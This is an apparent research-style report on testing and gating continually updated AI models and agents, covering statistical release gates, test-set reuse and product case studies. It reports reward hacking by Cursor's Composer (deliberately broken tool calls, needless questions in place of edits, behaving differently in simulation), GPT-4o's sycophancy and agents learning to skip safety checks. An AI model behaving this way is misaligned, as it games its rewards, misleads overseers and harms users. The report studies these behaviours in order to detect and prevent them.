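Even two tests of the same subject can give different results. The full-strength merge that cut the GSM8K score by 10.5 points cut the score on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, by only 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The model started at 15.4% on MATH-500, so its score had little room to fall. An operator should therefore choose tests that the original model does well on, and set a separate limit for each ability. *ESCROW* (2026), which concerns agents in business workflows, requires the pass rate for every category of task to stay close to its original level.

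Averages can also hide losses within a category. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve by editing their own written instructions. The usual gate accepts any edit that raises the average score. On one office-work benchmark, edits accepted this way made an agent running DeepSeek-V4 fail 42.8% of the questions it could already answer. The *SAGE* gate compares the old and new versions question by question and accepts an edit only if the gains reliably outweigh the losses. It would accept an edit with eight gains and no losses, but not one with five gains and three losses. With this gate, the share of questions lost fell to zero.

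### Comparing with the last version or the first

The gate in *STABLE* limited KL divergence to 0.7 bits, but after eight updates the model had drifted 1.56 bits from the original. The limit evidently applied to each update rather than to their total.

Aharon and colleagues measured a similar accumulation of accuracy losses. As they merged the four sound adapters one by one, the GSM8K score fell from 70.7% to 68.5%, 65.1%, 62.9% and 61.5%. A gate that rejects drops of more than seven points would accept all four updates if it compared each version with the previous one, but would reject the third, which is 7.8 points down, if it compared each version with the original.

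Comparing only with the original has a weakness too. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a skill whose success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26. The last version is within 0.05 of the first, so the gate would accept it, although the agent has lost almost everything it learned. Ma and Wu propose replacing the reference for a skill whenever tests confirm that a new version is at least as good. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) instead requires a gain on the current batch of tasks and no large loss on any recent batch.

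An operator can combine these approaches by comparing each update with the original model on refusals and other abilities that the agent must never lose, and with the best confirmed version so far on skills learned in use.

### When the gate is too strict

A gate that rejects everything prevents all harmful updates, but the agent learns nothing. Ma and Wu demonstrated this in a very simple simulation of a robot that learns to push objects. They allowed 2,000 test attempts per update:

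| Method | Updates adopted | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0% | 31.4% |
| Train on the new task only, no gate | 100% | 28.1% |
| Train with replay of old tasks, no gate | 100% | 100% |
| Gate with wide margins of error | 0% | 31.4% |
| Gate that compares paired attempts | 37.1% | 59.6% |

The paired gate let no harmful update through, but it missed 60% of the opportunities to adopt a good one, so an operator should count the good updates a gate rejects as well as the bad ones it stops. Training with replay did better without any gate, but the tasks were unusually easy to learn side by side, so a real agent may still need a gate.

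Strict gates are also hard to use with agents because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that an unchanged agent, when rerun, failed 25.9% of the tasks it had previously solved at every attempt. A gate that rejected any candidate for failing a previously solved task could therefore reject the version already in use. The operator has to run both the current version and the candidate several times to separate real losses from chance.

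### Returning to a larger model

Users can also move on to subjects that the gate never tested. In *SOMA* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large model answers the first few turns of a conversation while the software trains a LoRA adapter that teaches a small model to imitate the large one. The small model then takes over to save money, and the software keeps checking after the switch in case the user changes subject.

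Before the software switches from the large model to the small one, a gate compares their replies in 6 to 24 contexts and checks that the latest message resembles the earlier ones. If the subject later changes, so that recent messages differ too much from the start of the conversation, the software switches back to the large model until the small one passes the gate.

Cheng and colleagues tested this with abrupt changes of subject. The similarity columns give how closely the replies matched the large model's, out of 100:

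| Conversations | Similarity, no change of subject | Similarity after a change, small model continues | Similarity after a change, large model can return | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 96.4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 90.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical consultations | 93.2 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Price negotiations | 91.9 | 83.1 | 89.3 | 88.9% | 3.8% |

The return to the large model recovered most of the loss, though the software missed about one change in ten.

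Similarity is a weak substitute for correctness. On mathematics problems, the small model scored 90.7 for similarity but solved 41.6% of them, while the large model solved 48.3%. The acceptance batch is also small. With 24 independent contexts, Cheng and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of 0.5 at 95% confidence, on a disagreement measure that ranges from 0 to 1.

A continuously updated agent could use the same arrangement, with the last approved adapter or the base model in place of the large model. But *SOMA* monitors the topic of users' messages, so it would not detect an adapter that misbehaves while the topic stays the same.

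### Shadow runs and staged release

In a shadow run, the server sends each live request to both the current version and the candidate. Users receive only the current version's answer, and the operator compares both answers. This tests the candidate on requests missing from the stored tests, but takes roughly twice the computation.

Shadow runs are harder with agents because the candidate must not send a second email or delete a real file. The software can give the candidate the recorded results of the current version's actions, but these stop being useful once the candidate acts differently. From then on, the candidate needs a sandbox, a separate copy of the files and tools where its actions have no outside effect.

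*ETA* (2026) uses a related check on stored tasks for embodied agents, such as robots. A proposed change to the agent's skills or strategy must first reproduce its success on the original task, then show a gain on held-out tasks without any safety regression. The model can propose a change, but only separate software can release it.

A staged release gives the candidate to a small share of users first. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 sessions a day and the operator gives the candidate 1% of them. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 sessions has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing within three days, though somebody still has to notice it. If the operator releases a new version every night, each trial lasts only a day, and there is a 37% chance that such a fault will not appear during it. Training nightly but releasing weekly would allow longer trials.

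Staging does not work for personal adapters, because each one has a single user. The operator can try a new training method on a few people first, but every adapter the method produces is still new to the person who receives it. Personal adapters therefore depend more on stored tests and shadow runs.

### What factual questions miss about agents that use tools

A model tested on a question about a passage gives one answer, but an agent may take dozens of actions and can reach the right result in a dangerous way. For example, it might update a spreadsheet correctly after overwriting the only copy of the old one. A gate that checks only the final result would count this as a success.

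*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that past experience helped agents avoid repeated exploration but could encourage them to skip checks the current task needed. An agent that has found the right folder ten times may stop checking the folder before it deletes files. If its factual knowledge is unchanged, the questions in *STABLE* would not reveal the problem. A gate has to examine the agent's actions to catch it, for example whether the agent read a file before replacing it.

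Small losses also compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time, but at 98% per step this falls to 67%. A gate with a 7% budget would allow that one-point drop per step, even though it lowers the success rate on the whole task by 15 points.

An operator who compares update methods only on stored data may choose the one that performs worse in use. *ContinualDrive* (2026) repeatedly updated self-driving planners and measured how well they kept their earlier skills. For one planner, a method of protecting old skills outperformed ordinary LoRA training in simulated driving but had a higher error on stored data.

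*STABLE* also took its passages from a fixed dataset, so one edit could not affect what the model would learn from next. When an agent trains on its own sessions, each update can change the data for the next one, so a habit of skipping checks could reinforce itself. To measure this effect, researchers would have to let an agent generate its own training data through a long series of gated updates.

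## What mathematics can guarantee about a gate that is used repeatedly

Several of the gates described so far tested an update on a few dozen questions. Statistical theory gives the number of questions a gate needs for one reliable decision and shows how its mistakes add up over hundreds of decisions.

### The size of a single test

Suppose the current adapter answers 90% of questions correctly, and the operator wants to catch a candidate that would answer only 89%. Luck affects every test score, so the operator has to accept some errors. Here the gate may reject 5% of harmless candidates, and it must catch 80% of those that are a full point worse. The number of questions it needs is about

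n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V/d²,

where d is the fall to detect (0.01) and V is the variance, or spread, of the difference in score on one question. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%.

If the two versions answer separate sets of questions, V is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.188, and each version needs about 11,600 questions. If both answer the same questions, only their disagreements matter. For example, if the old version alone is correct on 3% of questions and the candidate alone is correct on 2%, V falls to about 0.05, and about 3,100 questions are enough.

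With only 200 shared questions, a gate that rejects a candidate only when the test shows a fall would catch about 16% of the candidates that are a point worse. The operator could instead accept a candidate only when the test rules out a one-point fall, but with the same 200 questions that gate would reject about 84% of harmless candidates.

For actions an agent should never take, the operator counts failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure in those trials raises that upper limit to about 0.16%. At 100,000 sessions a day, a rate of 0.1% means 100 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

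### A year of decisions

An operator who updates the adapter every five hours makes 1,752 decisions a year. If every update is harmless, a gate with a 5% error rate will wrongly reject about 88 of them. If every update is one point worse, a gate that catches 80% of such updates will release about 350. The wrongly released updates usually do more damage than the wrongly rejected ones, because later training starts from them.

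The operator can keep the chance of any mistaken rejection in the year below 5% by limiting the error rate of each decision to 0.05/1,752, or about 0.003%. By the formula above, detecting a one-point fall then takes about 11,800 shared questions instead of 3,100.

### Why a test set wears out

These calculations assume that the test questions had no influence on the candidate. This is true the first time the operator uses them. Afterwards, each result affects what the operator trains next, which favours versions that happen to suit those questions. For example, if 100 versions all have a true accuracy of 90% and make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 92.4% on a set of 1,000 questions.

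In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) slow this process by limiting what each test reveals. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on a hidden test set. If the two scores are close, it reports only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns a score with random noise added, as in differential privacy.

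A hidden set of n examples can support a number of checks that grows exponentially with n. But each overfitted candidate uses up part of a budget that grows at most with n². The guarantee also requires test examples drawn independently from the same source as the data the model will be used on.

#### Counting the possible histories

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how large a test set has to be if developers see only whether each model passed. After H results there are 2^H possible histories of passes and failures. A developer who responds to results in a predictable way could submit a different model after each history, so the test set has to be reliable for all of them at once. To measure accuracy to within e, with a chance δ of any error, it needs

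n = (ln 2^H + ln(1/δ))/(2e²)

labelled examples. The first three rows below are their figures for accuracy within one point and δ = 0.0001. The last two apply the same method to a year of five-hourly updates:

| Models tested | Developers learn the results | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 46,000 |
| 32 | No | 63,000 |
| 32 | Yes | 157,000 |
| 1,752 | No | 83,000 |
| 1,752 | Yes | 6.1 million |

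Keeping the gate's results secret would greatly reduce the labelling needed, but this is impossible when an agent is updated continuously. The next round of training starts from whichever version passed, so the result affects the next candidate even if no person sees it.

Dwork and colleagues offer a partial solution, which works because a history in which nearly every result is the same contains little information. If the operator replaces the test set after 20 rejections, far fewer histories are possible, and about 600,000 examples would be enough for 1,752 decisions.

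The software that Renggli and colleagues built raises an alarm when a test set has reached its limit, and developers can then use that set for development. For some common conditions, such as a limit on how many predictions may change, further techniques reduce the number of labels needed by up to a hundredfold. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, assuming an engineer needs two seconds per label. Checking whether an agent handled a long task safely can take many minutes, so an operator would need automatic checks to label that many.

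### Requiring evidence of improvement

A gate can also require good evidence that a candidate is better before releasing it. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence policy improvement, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the method as using a confidence bound to test whether a candidate meets a performance requirement. If the evidence is too weak, the current policy stays in use.

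One such lower bound on the improvement is

L = (average gain) − √(2 ln(1/α)/n),

where α is the permitted error rate. A candidate that scores two points higher on 10,000 shared questions has a lower bound of −0.4 points at α = 0.05, so the gate rejects it. With the same gain on 20,000 questions, the bound is +0.3 points and the gate accepts. The operator has to fix n in advance. Adding questions until the candidate passes would push the error rate above 5%.

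#### Betting on each disagreement

Sequential tests let the operator check the evidence after every question and stop early. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies one to agents that edit their own prompts. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1. The stake rises by half when only the candidate answers a question correctly, and falls by half when only the current version does. The gate releases the candidate once the stake reaches 20.

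If the candidate is no better, these bets are fair at best, and a theorem called Ville's inequality says the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. After three losses, the candidate needs 13 wins.

ZayxShawn compared the betting gate with a greedy gate, which accepts any increase in score on 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, small Qwen2.5 agents with the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On a separate test of 120 questions, 72 to 100% of these edits brought no gain. The smallest agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. With the betting gate, the agents accepted fewer than one edit per run and stayed at about their original accuracy.

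However, the betting gate can miss small gains. A candidate that is one point better and disagrees with the current version on 5% of questions wins 60% of the disagreements. If each bet is half the stake, the candidate must win more than about 63% of them for the stake to grow in the long run, so the gate will usually reject it however many questions it answers. If each bet were a fifth of the stake, the gate could accept this candidate after about 3,000 questions.

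*Masked Erosion* (2026) points out a related limit on paired tests. If the two versions never disagree, a gate that uses one will not accept the candidate, however many questions the test contains. It would therefore reject an update that teaches something outside the test.

### One error budget for the whole run

The guarantee in *PACE* covers one candidate at a time. If none of 1,752 candidates is an improvement, the gate could still release up to 88 of them on average. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of making even one mistaken release to δ over the whole run. They divide δ among the tests, for example by giving test number k an error rate of

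α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)).

These rates add up to at most δ, however long the run lasts. With δ = 0.05, the maximum error rate is 2.5% for the first test, 0.045% for the tenth and about 1 in 61 million for the 1,752nd. By the earlier formula, having an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement requires about 3,900 shared questions in the first test and about 20,000 in the last.

In one simulation, Wu and colleagues let a program adjust its own settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. When it accepted every change that passed a brief check, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that did not help. With the error budget, none of the 2,000 runs included such a change, and the program solved 77.7% of tasks at the end, compared with 75.8% under the brief check. The error budget required about nine times as many comparisons. However, giving every test a fixed 5% error rate also avoided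 accepting any unhelpful changes in this simulation, and it needed fewer comparisons.

The shared budget made more difference in a second set of simulations, where it reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But almost all the mistakes it prevented were accepting changes that had no effect, and the program performed worse at the end because the gate had also rejected more of the useful changes.

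The gate was also tested on an image classifier, using 25,000 fresh draws from a pool of images for each decision. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws where the current version was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the current version was right, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate had gained 0.4 points on the images used to select it, but its corresponding counts on the gate's draws were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it.

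A shrinking budget can eventually stop an agent from learning. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from each test is limited, the expected number of accepted updates is finite, even if the agent runs forever. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on their budget but does not prove that the combined system is safe. The agent may find weaknesses in the test, and each accepted edit changes the conditions under which the operator judges the next one.

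#### Allowing a share of mistakes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a gate, TRUST, that allows some mistakes but limits their share of all accepted updates. A mistake is an update that makes the agent worse by at least a set margin.

In their experiments, the share could be at most 30% and the run lasted 30 rounds. If each round gets an equal part of the budget, its permitted error rate is

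α = 0.01 × (1 + number of updates accepted so far).

A gate that has already accepted nine updates can therefore use an error rate of 10% for the next one. In the full method, a language model also reads each proposal and assigns more of the budget to those it judges promising. Poor judgements waste budget but do not break the guarantee.

Gao and colleagues tested agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflow, with no change to the model's weights. The table shows averages over three benchmarks and two models, and here any accepted update without a gain counts as a mistake:

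| Gate | Final gain in score | Mistakes among accepted updates |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate accepted a total of three updates across all the runs. TRUST was much less strict but still accepted only 11 to 21% of the candidates that were real improvements, depending on the benchmark and model. Despite its many mistakes, the greedy gate ended only about one point behind TRUST on average.

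The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With a margin of 10 points, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to make the agent at least 10 points worse. It also holds only if the operator chooses a correction at least as large as the advantage candidates gain from the reuse of the 200 test questions. Gao and colleagues have no method for measuring that advantage.

### Small losses that every test permits

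As with the merged adapters, small losses can add up when a gate compares each version only with the last, even if the gate makes no statistical errors. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in software that diagnoses a disease. The simulated approval policy allowed a loss of up to five points in either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), if the other measure improved.

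In the simulation, each new version scored 2.5 points lower on one measure and 1.25 points higher on the other, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. Every version was acceptable compared with the one before it, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. At that rate, both would be 12.5 points lower after 20 updates.

Their remedy compares every candidate with all previously approved versions. To avoid running out of error budget, it limits mistakes only within a moving window of 15 updates, and each test's share of the budget becomes available again once the test leaves the window. This stopped the decline. In a second simulation, where proposals alternated between getting better and getting worse, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance because its tests were less strict.

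Feng and colleagues assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that their error control fails when the data change over time. An agent's data change in this way when its users give it new kinds of tasks.

### Limits on any automatic gate

Part of the difficulty would remain even with unlimited test data. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats agents as computer programs and proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof covers programs with no limit on running time and proposals that can refer to themselves. If each evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, exhaustive checking can decide correctly, but only about the score measured within those limits.

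An operator can, however, prove that the gate follows its own rules. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate with only 72 possible input combinations, so a program could check all of them. The checks confirmed, for example, that the gate never accepts a tie, that the agent cannot edit the acceptance criteria, and that the operator can undo any accepted change in one step. They would not show whether the test scores going into the gate were accurate.

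### Limiting how far behaviour can move

The methods so far need correct answers to score each version against. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, by Ariq and Shahid (October 2026), instead limits how much behaviour may change on older inputs. Their gate is called CABA, for Certified Anchor-Based Adaptation, and works as follows:

1. Before training, the operator sets aside some of the new data as anchors. The trainer never sees them.
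2. The trainer produces a candidate from the rest.
3. The gate tries 20 steps from the current weights towards the candidate's, from 5% of the way to 100%. At each step it calculates KL(old‖new) on every anchor stored from earlier updates and records the largest value.
4. It releases the largest step at which that value is within a budget ε. If every step exceeds the budget, the current version stays in use.

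The gate in *STABLE* also shrinks updates, but it averages the divergence across anchors. If one anchor among 1,000 has a divergence of 5 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.005. CABA uses the maximum, which would reveal the change, but a single outdated or corrupted anchor can then block a useful update.

The gate has to try every step because KL divergence may rise and fall between the old adapter and the candidate. This can happen with LoRA if the gate averages the A and B matrices separately. For example, suppose each matrix has one weight, with B = 1 and A = 1 in the old version and B = −1 and A = −1 in the candidate. The product BA is 1 in both versions, so they behave identically, but halfway between them both weights are zero and the adapter has no effect.

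#### From the anchors to other inputs

The measurements cover only the anchors. For other inputs of the kind the operator wants to protect, Ariq and Shahid prove that the divergence is at most

ε + L × ρ.

Here ρ is the greatest distance from any protected input to its nearest anchor, measured between the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. L is the highest rate at which the divergence can change with distance. With ε = 0.05, L = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 0.15.

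The result assumes that every protected input is within ρ of an anchor and that L holds for all protected inputs, including those the operator never tested. Using the largest rate seen in a sample as L would not be enough.

The first assumption takes many anchors to satisfy when some situations are rare. If 1,000 small regions cover the protected inputs, and the least common region accounts for 1 input in 10,000, the proof requires about 99,000 random anchors for 95% confidence that every region contains at least one. An operator who knows which rare situations are dangerous can deliberately add anchors for them.

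As with any reused test, the gate's decisions gradually reveal information about the anchors. The proof remains valid if the anchors cover the protected inputs, but a claim based on random sampling would need fresh anchors or a correction for reuse.

#### The test on phone sensors

Ariq and Shahid tried CABA on recordings from phone motion sensors, with no language model involved. A simple classifier learned to recognise six activities from five groups of people, one group after another. The gate used up to 1,280 anchors and a budget of 0.05. The averages over three runs were:

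| Method | Final accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Train on each group, no gate | 93.04% | 1.01 points |
| Train with replay of earlier groups | 93.17% | 0.85 points |
| CABA | 88.48% | 0.00 points |
| Stop after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 points |

Training on the later groups raised accuracy by 8.6 points without a gate and by 4.1 points with CABA. The gate prevented a loss of one point, but it also prevented more than half of the gain. Lowering the budget to 0.02 reduced final accuracy further, to 86.17%.

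The experiment measured the divergence on the anchors but did not estimate L or ρ, so it does not give a value for the full limit. It also did not compare CABA with *STABLE*. In a language model, LoRA changes the internal representations as well as the final output, so the operator would have to run both complete models on the stored text.

### How permitted changes add up

If an agent takes H steps per task and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, Ariq and Shahid show that a series of updates can change its average reward per step by at most

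√(Hκ₁/2) + √(Hκ₂/2) + … ,

with one term for each update. Each κ is that update's limit on KL divergence for all protected inputs, or ε + Lρ.

Even if Lρ were zero, a budget of 0.05 on a ten-step task would allow the average reward to change by up to √(10 × 0.05/2) = 0.5 after one update. After two updates the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their average can never change by more than 1. On a 20-step task, the bound would be 0.71 after a single update.

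The actual change may be far smaller, because the formula assumes that every update causes the largest possible change, always in the same direction. But to guarantee a change of at most 0.1 over 365 daily updates using this formula, an operator would have to limit each update to a KL divergence of about 0.000000015. The budget in the sensor experiment was more than three million times larger.

Comparing each version directly with the original avoids adding up the limits for successive updates. For the ten-step task, limiting divergence from the original to 0.002 guarantees a change of at most 0.1, however many updates there have been. The adapter could then barely change its behaviour on any protected input, so this limit suits refusals better than skills the agent is still learning.

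## Records from products that keep changing after release

Companies that keep updating models in public use have published some accounts of what went well and what went wrong. Most describe changes to a model that all users share, and none describes a private adapter for each user. They are still useful because, unlike the experiments, they cover millions of real users, several changes at once, and delays before anyone notices a fault.

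### Cursor's autocomplete model

Cursor makes a code editor whose AI tools include Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model using data about which suggestions users accept. The company has plenty of this data because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

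In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore encourages a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, whose average reward is 0.15, and discourages one with a 10% chance, whose average reward is −0.15. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to other suggestions elsewhere in the code.

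The training formula works only on suggestions that the current version made, so Cursor needs fresh data after every update. It releases the new version, collects users' responses and trains again. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain describes no test that a version had to pass before users received it.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain is mostly in fewer interruptions. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, still accept about 30, and reject about 49 instead of 70.

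The rate at which users accept suggestions can be a misleading target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted text stays in the code.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar system for Composer, Cursor's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands. Each cycle has five steps:

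1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. A data pipeline turns billions of tokens of use into rewards.
3. The trainer adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

The whole process takes about five hours. Of the systems described so far, Composer comes closest to continuous updating with an evaluation gate, but Jackson and colleagues do not give the gate's thresholds, the number of test tasks or the share of versions it rejects. They also do not mention testing whether versions refuse harmful requests or leak private data.

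One of the suites is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions with the agent. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two well-known public benchmarks. Because the tasks are private, the model is less likely to have already seen the answers. Cursor also updates the set regularly, which should slow the loss of reliability that comes from using the same questions for many decisions.

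In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Cursor reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, margins of error or starting values. Jackson and colleagues also do not say how many updates produced the gains or how long the gains lasted. If the training rewards came from the same kinds of user response that the first two results measure, those results mainly show that training improved the measures it targeted.

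#### How far this applies to adapters

Cursor updates every weight of one shared model, so each user's behaviour can affect the answers others get. Undoing an update also involves far more data than swapping an adapter. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an engineer from the hosting company Fireworks says a complete copy of Composer 2 is about one terabyte, roughly 12,000 times the size of the 84-megabyte adapter in the earlier storage example.

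Jackson and colleagues say that live rewards are noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. In five hours, one person would generate only a tiny fraction of the billions of tokens that Cursor collects. A private adapter would therefore need either much more time between updates or more informative feedback, such as the written corrections in OpenClaw-RL. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would fall between a private adapter and a model shared by all users.

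Later sources add little evidence about the five-hourly updates. In August 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* still advertised improved versions several times a day but gave no new A/B results. It reported CursorBench scores of 63.2% for Composer 2.5 and 52.2% for Composer 2, but Composer 2.5 was a separate release with its own large training run, so the difference doesn't show how much the updates contributed. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company that month (Cursor, 2026), and the product took the name Grok Build on 30 November (Exame, *Cursor vira Grok Build*, 2026).

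### How Composer exploited its rewards

A model can learn to earn a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from live training.

The first problem involved **broken tool calls**. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company discovered the problem.

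The second involved **unnecessary questions**. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, but it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often sensible, but the reward function never shifted back in favour of editing, however many questions Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits dropped. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

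The second exploit could also make an A/B result look better, and Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the A/B test came before or after the fix. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which 95% stay in the code, and 20 risky edits, of which half stay, so 86% stay overall. If the agent replaces ten of the risky edits with questions, 81 of the remaining 90 edits stay, or 90%, although the agent has done less work. A gate should therefore check how much work an agent completes as well as the quality of that work.

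Simulated training has the same weakness. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model that began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using no tool except the terminal. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes detect when it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently there. This is a reason to train on real use, but it also makes any gate that relies on simulated tasks less reliable.

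### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in live training, because real users with work to do are less likely than a benchmark to reward bad output. That is plausible for code that fails to run. But in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and many users seem to have rewarded a fault in it.

The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had made several checks before release:

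| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety tests | Mostly concerned harm by malicious users; did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

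OpenAI weighed the favourable measurements against the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers' warning was easy to dismiss because they had not specifically named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.

The GPT‑4o update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

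#### The rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version.

The full rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that free users had the old version back and paying users were still waiting. An adapter swap of under 100 milliseconds on one server is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a large company can undo an update for everyone.

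The two days it took to recognise the fault would matter even more if updates were continuous. At Composer's pace, about ten versions would follow a faulty one in that time, and each might inherit the fault.

#### Changes to the release process

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, even when A/B results were good and the evidence for the problems rested on judgement. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

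A five-hour cycle leaves little time for volunteers to try a version or for experts to discuss their doubts. An operator could reserve those checks for a weekly release, but any daily versions released to users would then have passed only automatic tests.

### Faults outside the weights

Users can get worse answers even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve its Claude models:

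| Fault | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| A configuration error corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Answers in English sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters |
| A software change exposed a compiler bug | From late August; reversed for two models on 4 and 12 September | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

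The compiler bug emerged because engineers removed an old workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault. The bug appeared only under some conditions, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once this happened, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than one would expect from the overall error rate.

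#### Why tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, checks some answers by hand and releases changes to a small group first. Its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

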